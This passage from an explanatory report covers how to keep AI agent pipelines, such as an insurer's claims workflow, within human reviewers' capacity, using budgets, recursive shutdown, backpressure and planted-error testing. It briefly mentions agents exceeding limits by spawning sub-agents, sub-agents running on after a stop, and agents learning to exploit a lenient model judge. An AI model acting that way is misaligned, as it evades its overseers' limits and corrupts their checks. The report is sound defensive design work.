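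The breaker in Mehan and Saluja's simulation opens when half of all requests fail and stays open for 30 seconds. This can block requests that would have succeeded. If each query has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, three tries would get an answer for 87.5 per cent of claims, while an open breaker lets none through. Breakers are therefore most useful in a complete outage, or in an overload where further requests make the failure worse.

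A protective limit can also fail by blocking every request. Pandey and Singh describe a gateway that counted the requests in progress and rejected any above a maximum. When a model provider failed, the gateway did not subtract some requests from the count after they ended. The count eventually reached the maximum, and the gateway rejected every new request from the affected account, although none were in progress. Making old entries expire, or always subtracting a request when it ends, prevents this.

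Duplicate detection deals with repeats that get past the other limits. If structured handoffs attach a claim number and version to every letter, the software can recognise a second letter about the same claim, even when the drafting agent has reworded it, and show the approver only one. The newer letter may correct a mistake in the first, so rather than always discarding it, it would be safer to let it replace an earlier version the approver hasn't decided on and keep both in the log.

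### Giving each claim one budget

The triage agent and its sub-agent had separate retry limits, but they still sent the failing database 36 queries. A shared budget would limit their combined retries. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a budget that limits time, cost, retries, new plans, and switches to other tools or models. Failed attempts count towards the budget because they also use time and money.

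When the agent delegates work, its sub-agents have to share the claim's existing budget. If the insurer allows six database queries per claim and the sub-agent draws on the same six, the database receives 6 queries instead of 36. If every sub-agent starts with a new allowance, the agent can exceed the limit by delegating.

Spending needs a limit as well. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agent systems exceeded their budgets in production, though it doesn't show how common such cases are.

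*HiveMind* gives each agent its own token limit from a pool that all the claims share, to keep one looping claim from using up the pool. The software warns the agent at 85 per cent of its limit. At 100 per cent, it saves the agent's state and stops the agent, so a person can later resume the task.

Caps on sub-agents can limit how many run at once or how many a task may create in total. With a limit of 20 at a time, all 125 price searches for the flooded house would still run, but over seven rounds. Only a limit on the total would reduce the work, and if the insurer sets it too low, some damaged items will go without a price. A task that reaches its limit may also need a person's help, so caps can add to the approver's queue.

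### Stopping an agent together with its sub-agents

If an operator stops the assessment agent for the flooded house, the 30 sub-agents it created may keep running and sending requests. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to every sub-agent it has created. The signal has to stop the agents as well as their current calls, because an agent that is still running could retry those calls.

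A stop signal can get lost, for instance if the assessment agent crashes before passing it on. As a backup, Reid and colleagues suggest a time limit after which each agent shuts itself down. Sub-agents should inherit the remaining time, since a fresh limit would let the work continue indefinitely through new agents. With a one-hour limit, an abandoned sub-agent that searches for a price every 30 seconds can send at most 120 more requests.

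## Keeping the review load within human capacity

Controls between the agents remove some wrong letters and most stray requests, but the insurer's approver must still decide nine claims an hour. Controls at the human checkpoint can change how many cases arrive, how much time each gets, or what share of faults the approver catches.

Reid and colleagues list six controls for oversight saturation but report no tests of them, so the evidence in the last column comes from other work.

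| Control | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum load per reviewer | Arrivals and time per case | No controlled test; the curl project closed its intake for a month |
| Sorting by risk | Arrivals | In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut prompts, but people blocked fewer excessive actions |
| Tools to search and summarise logs | Time per case and detection | In a small browser study, a better display saved some time but people found no more errors |
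| Authority to stop agents or undo their actions | Arrivals and lasting harm | No test; OpenAI's responders let a run continue after an alarm |
| Planted errors | Measures detection | Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands |
| Some cases kept for people to decide | Detection in the long run | Doctors found fewer growths without AI after using it, but nobody there tested this remedy |

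### A maximum load for each reviewer

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, level of risk and time period. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The insurer should set the maximum well below the 12 cases an hour that its approver can examine, because cases face long waits even before the load reaches capacity.

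Software can enforce the maximum through backpressure. For example, the drafting agent might be allowed to submit a letter only while fewer than ten cases await a decision. When the queue is full, the drafting agent stops, then the agents before it stop, and new claims wait at intake. If cases arrive at random at the normal load, the queue would be full for about 6 per cent of them (0.75¹⁰), or four a day.

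Customers wait just as long as they would with a longer queue, but the approver no longer faces a growing pile of finished letters. Faults are also easier to repair. If the software sends 120 duplicates, the approver can spot the problem in the first few, and a technician can delete the rest before they reach the queue.

A limit on the number of cases may not limit the work, because some cases take much longer than others. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references. He proposes estimating the load from countable features like these, so that nobody has to read a submission to find out how long it will take. The score is untested, but the insurer could apply the idea by limiting review to an estimated 45 minutes an hour, counting three minutes for a stolen bicycle and 15 for a flooded house.

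The budget should also protect the time reviewers have for each case. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. A promotion can change other things about an examiner's work, but the examiners' situation is closer to the approver's than most laboratory experiments are.

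### curl's month without reports

The curl project tried an extreme load limit in 2026, when it accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. According to Stenberg's announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), customers with paid support contracts kept their service, and the project postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for reports that might have piled up.

Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says the maintainers felt relief almost immediately and went back to reviewing proposed features. One person emailed him a report during the closure, and he ignored it. The surge of reports that the team had feared on reopening did not come. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, seven reports arrived in the first week, and the team had confirmed one as a new vulnerability. A week later, Stenberg still called the frequency of reports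 "rather low".

Most reporters therefore don't seem to have saved up their findings for August. The closure may have helped cause the quiet, since Stenberg saw little slowdown on other security teams that had stayed open. It gave the maintainers a rest but didn't lower the load in the longer run. The September release fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl and its library, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced 22 for the release of 14 October.

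In August, Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from the intake limit. One of the 22 vulnerabilities was rated high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021, and the project moved its release forward to fix it. A similar report in July could have waited a month unless it came through a paying customer. An intake limit therefore needs an emergency route and someone available to judge what counts as an emergency.

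### Sorting cases by risk

Reid and colleagues recommend that software handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, doubtful or likely to do great harm, or that affect the outside world. If the insurer automatically paid four small, invoice-backed claims out of the nine it handles each hour, the approver could spend nine minutes on each of the other five with no increase in total work.

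The sorting rule should not depend only on an agent noticing that it might be wrong, because the burst-pipe refusal looked clear-cut. If the rule had required people to review all refusals, this one would have gone to the approver.

Small payments can also add up to a large risk. Four payments an hour come to 8,000 in a year of 250 eight-hour days, so an error that overpays each by €50 would cost €400,000. The insurer needs to limit both the size of each payment and the total that software can pay out, and someone should check a random sample of the payments.

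Open-source projects have similar reasons to sort their reports. Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that most bugs sent to the Linux kernel's security team are ordinary bugs. At curl, more than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that since 26 October 2026 the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and has kept only the more serious ones private.

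Stenberg does not expect this change to reduce the work each report needs. He hopes more people will share the work, so the change adds reviewers without reducing the number of incoming reports. However, attackers learn of minor flaws a little earlier. A reporter could also publish a serious flaw by mistake, but Stenberg says reporters practically never understate severity. Sorting by their labels is therefore fairly safe, though exaggerated labels will still send unnecessary work to the private list.

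### One cause, one decision

When the policy database fails, the approver gets 27 escalations an hour that all have the same cause. Software could group them by the service that failed and the time of the failure, then show the approver one item with a count instead of 27 separate ones.

The approver can make one decision about the database, such as holding all the affected claims until a technician repairs it. Each claim still needs its own decision afterwards. If the approver could approve the whole group with one click, a single misjudgement would affect every customer in it, and a fraudulent claim that arrived during the failure would go through with the rest.

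The Linux kernel developers try to prevent duplicate bug reports. Under their new guidance, reporters should treat bugs found with AI as public, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Several people often find the same bug within a day, and a public report lets the others see that it is already known. Reporters should still keep the reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, private.

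### When nobody can review in time

According to Besanson, an organisation has four options if reviews take longer than the time in which an action can be undone. It can add reviewers, change the escalation rule, block that type of action altogether, or use default-deny. His evaluation used a simulated purchasing task, which can't show how overloaded people would behave.

The insurer has to define what "deny" means for each action. An unreviewed payment stays in the account, and an unreviewed refusal letter stays unsent, so the claim remains open. Software that took "deny" literally and turned "no decision yet" into "claim refused" would harm the customer.

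An agent's reaction to a denial can also add to the queue. In Besanson's design, an agent plans again after a person denies its request. If the software reports a missed review deadline as a denial, the drafting agent may rewrite the letter and resubmit it while the queue is still full. The software should therefore report rejected and unreviewed cases to the agent differently, and an unreviewed case should wait.

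Reviewers also need a way to stop errors at their source. Reid and colleagues recommend giving them authority to stop an agent, pause the workflow, withdraw access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, or switch to manual work. A reviewer who can only reject letters can block one that contains a misread date, but can't stop the intake agent from misreading more dates.

The insurer can work out in advance how large a backlog a halt would create. A two-hour halt leaves 18 claims waiting. With the usual spare capacity of three cases an hour, the approver can clear them in six hours. A written trigger, such as three faults of the same kind in a day, would mean the approver didn't have to argue for the halt. Without one, the person with authority to halt may not use it, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when the test run continued despite an alarm.

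### What a filter passes when faults are rare

In automated pre-review, software checks every case and sends only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose a filter flags 90 per cent of faulty letters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 letters.

| Faulty letters | Faulty and flagged | Faulty and passed | Sound but flagged | Letters for the approver | Share of flagged letters that are faulty |
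|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 135 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 59 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 51 | 2% |

When the agents produce one faulty letter instead of ten, the approver's workload hardly falls, because most of the flagged letters are false alarms. With one faulty letter, cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the letters for review from 51 to 11. Catching more of the faults would make almost no difference to the workload.

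Whether the filter reduces harm depends on how well the approver would do without it. If 10 of 1,000 letters are faulty, an approver who reads everything and catches 80 per cent lets two through. With the filter, one faulty letter never reaches the approver, who misses an average of 1.8 of the other nine, so 2.8 go out. This result is slightly worse, but the approver reads 94 per cent less. If overload had reduced the approver's detection rate to 40 per cent, six would go out without the filter, and the filter would be a clear improvement.

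These figures hold only if the filter catches 90 per cent of the faults this pipeline actually makes. If six of the ten faults are mistakes the underlying model makes every time, such as reading 03/05 as 5 March, a filter built on the same model might miss all six and catch 90 per cent of the other four. Then 6.4 faulty letters would pass without further review. A test with randomly altered letters could still show a 90 per cent detection rate.

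Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so switching suppliers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Reid and colleagues add that a model used as a judge may be too lenient towards the system it evaluates, and that agents trained on its scores may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Besanson describes a check that needs another model call as "structurally suspect", because it is as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to control. He prefers fixed rules about amounts, identities and other structured data. These rules can flag an ambiguous date but can't determine whether a photograph shows flood damage.

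curl's experience with an automated scanner shows how much depends on what a filter has to decide. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. The scanner had thus found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, which the project had recently raised. Stenberg filed the reports over several days to soften the effect on the team, which was backpressure by hand.

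### Measuring what reviewers catch

An organisation can plant errors to measure how many faults its reviewers find. The insurer could add one faulty letter a day to the approver's 72 cases and have the software withdraw it before it reaches a customer. The extra letter would take the approver about five minutes.

Suppose the approver catches 16 of 20 planted errors in a month. The estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 per cent. If the approver caught 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to 71 to 87 per cent. Planting one error a day is therefore enough to detect a drop to 40 per cent within a month or so, but not a drop from 80 to 70.

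The result also helps estimate how many faults got through. If the approver caught 200 real faults in the same month, there were probably about 250, of which about 50 went out. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A payment with an extra zero is easier to spot than a wrong date, so a test made only of obvious errors would overstate the approver's detection rate. The insurer should also count the correct letters that the approver rejects, because anyone can catch more planted errors by rejecting more letters.

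Reid and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers on past cases. Someone with plenty of time first works out the right answers, and reviewers then judge the same cases under their normal load. Comparing the two sets of answers shows what reviewers miss in daily work. By comparing results from busy and quiet hours, the insurer could also gather evidence on how load affects detection, which published experiments have not yet provided.

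Keeping some cases for people also takes little extra time. If the approver assessed one claim in 20 from the original form before seeing the agents' answer, and each of those claims took eight minutes instead of five, it would add about 11 minutes to the day. It would also keep the approver in practice and provide an independent check on the agents.

### Rules for what may enter the queue

The kernel's guidance on AI-assisted reports mainly reduces the time each report takes. The draft by Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation* requires short, plain-text reports with the affected files and the impact at the top. Reporters should claim only consequences they can verify, and should test a reproducer and a proposed fix. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't follow this guidance. The kernel project accepted a revised version on 12 May 2026. Tarreau described it as a small improvement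 that could help in the short term, and proposed to "observe the effects" but gave no figures for them.

AI tools make some of these conditions easy to meet. Stenberg says that creating a reproducer used to be complicated and now takes only a prompt or two. Requiring one still saves maintainers time, but it probably deters fewer people from reporting. The length rule is harder for AI-written reports to meet, as Stenberg says they run to hundreds of lines.

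curl tried to reduce arrivals by ending its payments for reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, noted in February that submissions had fallen substantially, perhaps partly because the project had also changed platforms. By April, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent as vulnerabilities. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reports, but it did not keep the total down.

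Other rules limit who can submit and how often. Naito notes that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. GitHub lets a project temporarily block contributions from accounts less than a day old, or from anyone who has not contributed before. Stenberg wants a security reporting system to offer limits on the number of reports and on account age.

Critics object that caps turn away good work, which is true of caps that ignore content. If 15 of every 100 reports describe real vulnerabilities and a project accepts 50 at random, it turns away seven or eight real ones on average. A limit of two reports per person each month doesn't affect a newcomer's first submission, but a rule that admits only earlier contributors excludes every newcomer.

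Accepting unlimited submissions can also delay good work. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* apologised for not merging more of the changes proposed to curl, because security reports had taken up his time. Those contributors had to wait even though no cap limited their submissions.

Naito argues that a right to submit is not a right to immediate review, so submissions above the cap can wait. In his simulation, a cap combined with a price on review time delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. The inputs were assumptions, and most runs lost the advantage if the effect wore off within about six years. Waiting may be tolerable for a journal article, but it is riskier for a security flaw that attackers can find with the same tools. An insurer also can't tell a customer with a burst pipe to submit her claim next month, so it has to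 cap its agents' requests rather than customers' claims.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to interrupt its operation. They should also be able to keep automation bias in mind.

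The article sets no maximum number of cases and no minimum time for a decision. Naito argues that it presupposes reviewers with enough capacity. Besanson argues that the word "effectively" implies a workload requirement, because oversight does not meet the substance of the article if the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which an action can be undone. This reading is sensible, but Besanson acknowledges that legal scholars dispute how to translate the Act's text into operational duties.

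The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the home insurer's claims pipeline would probably fall outside Article 14. The article would apply to a health insurer that uses AI to set premiums, but it doesn't specify how many decisions one person may review in an hour.
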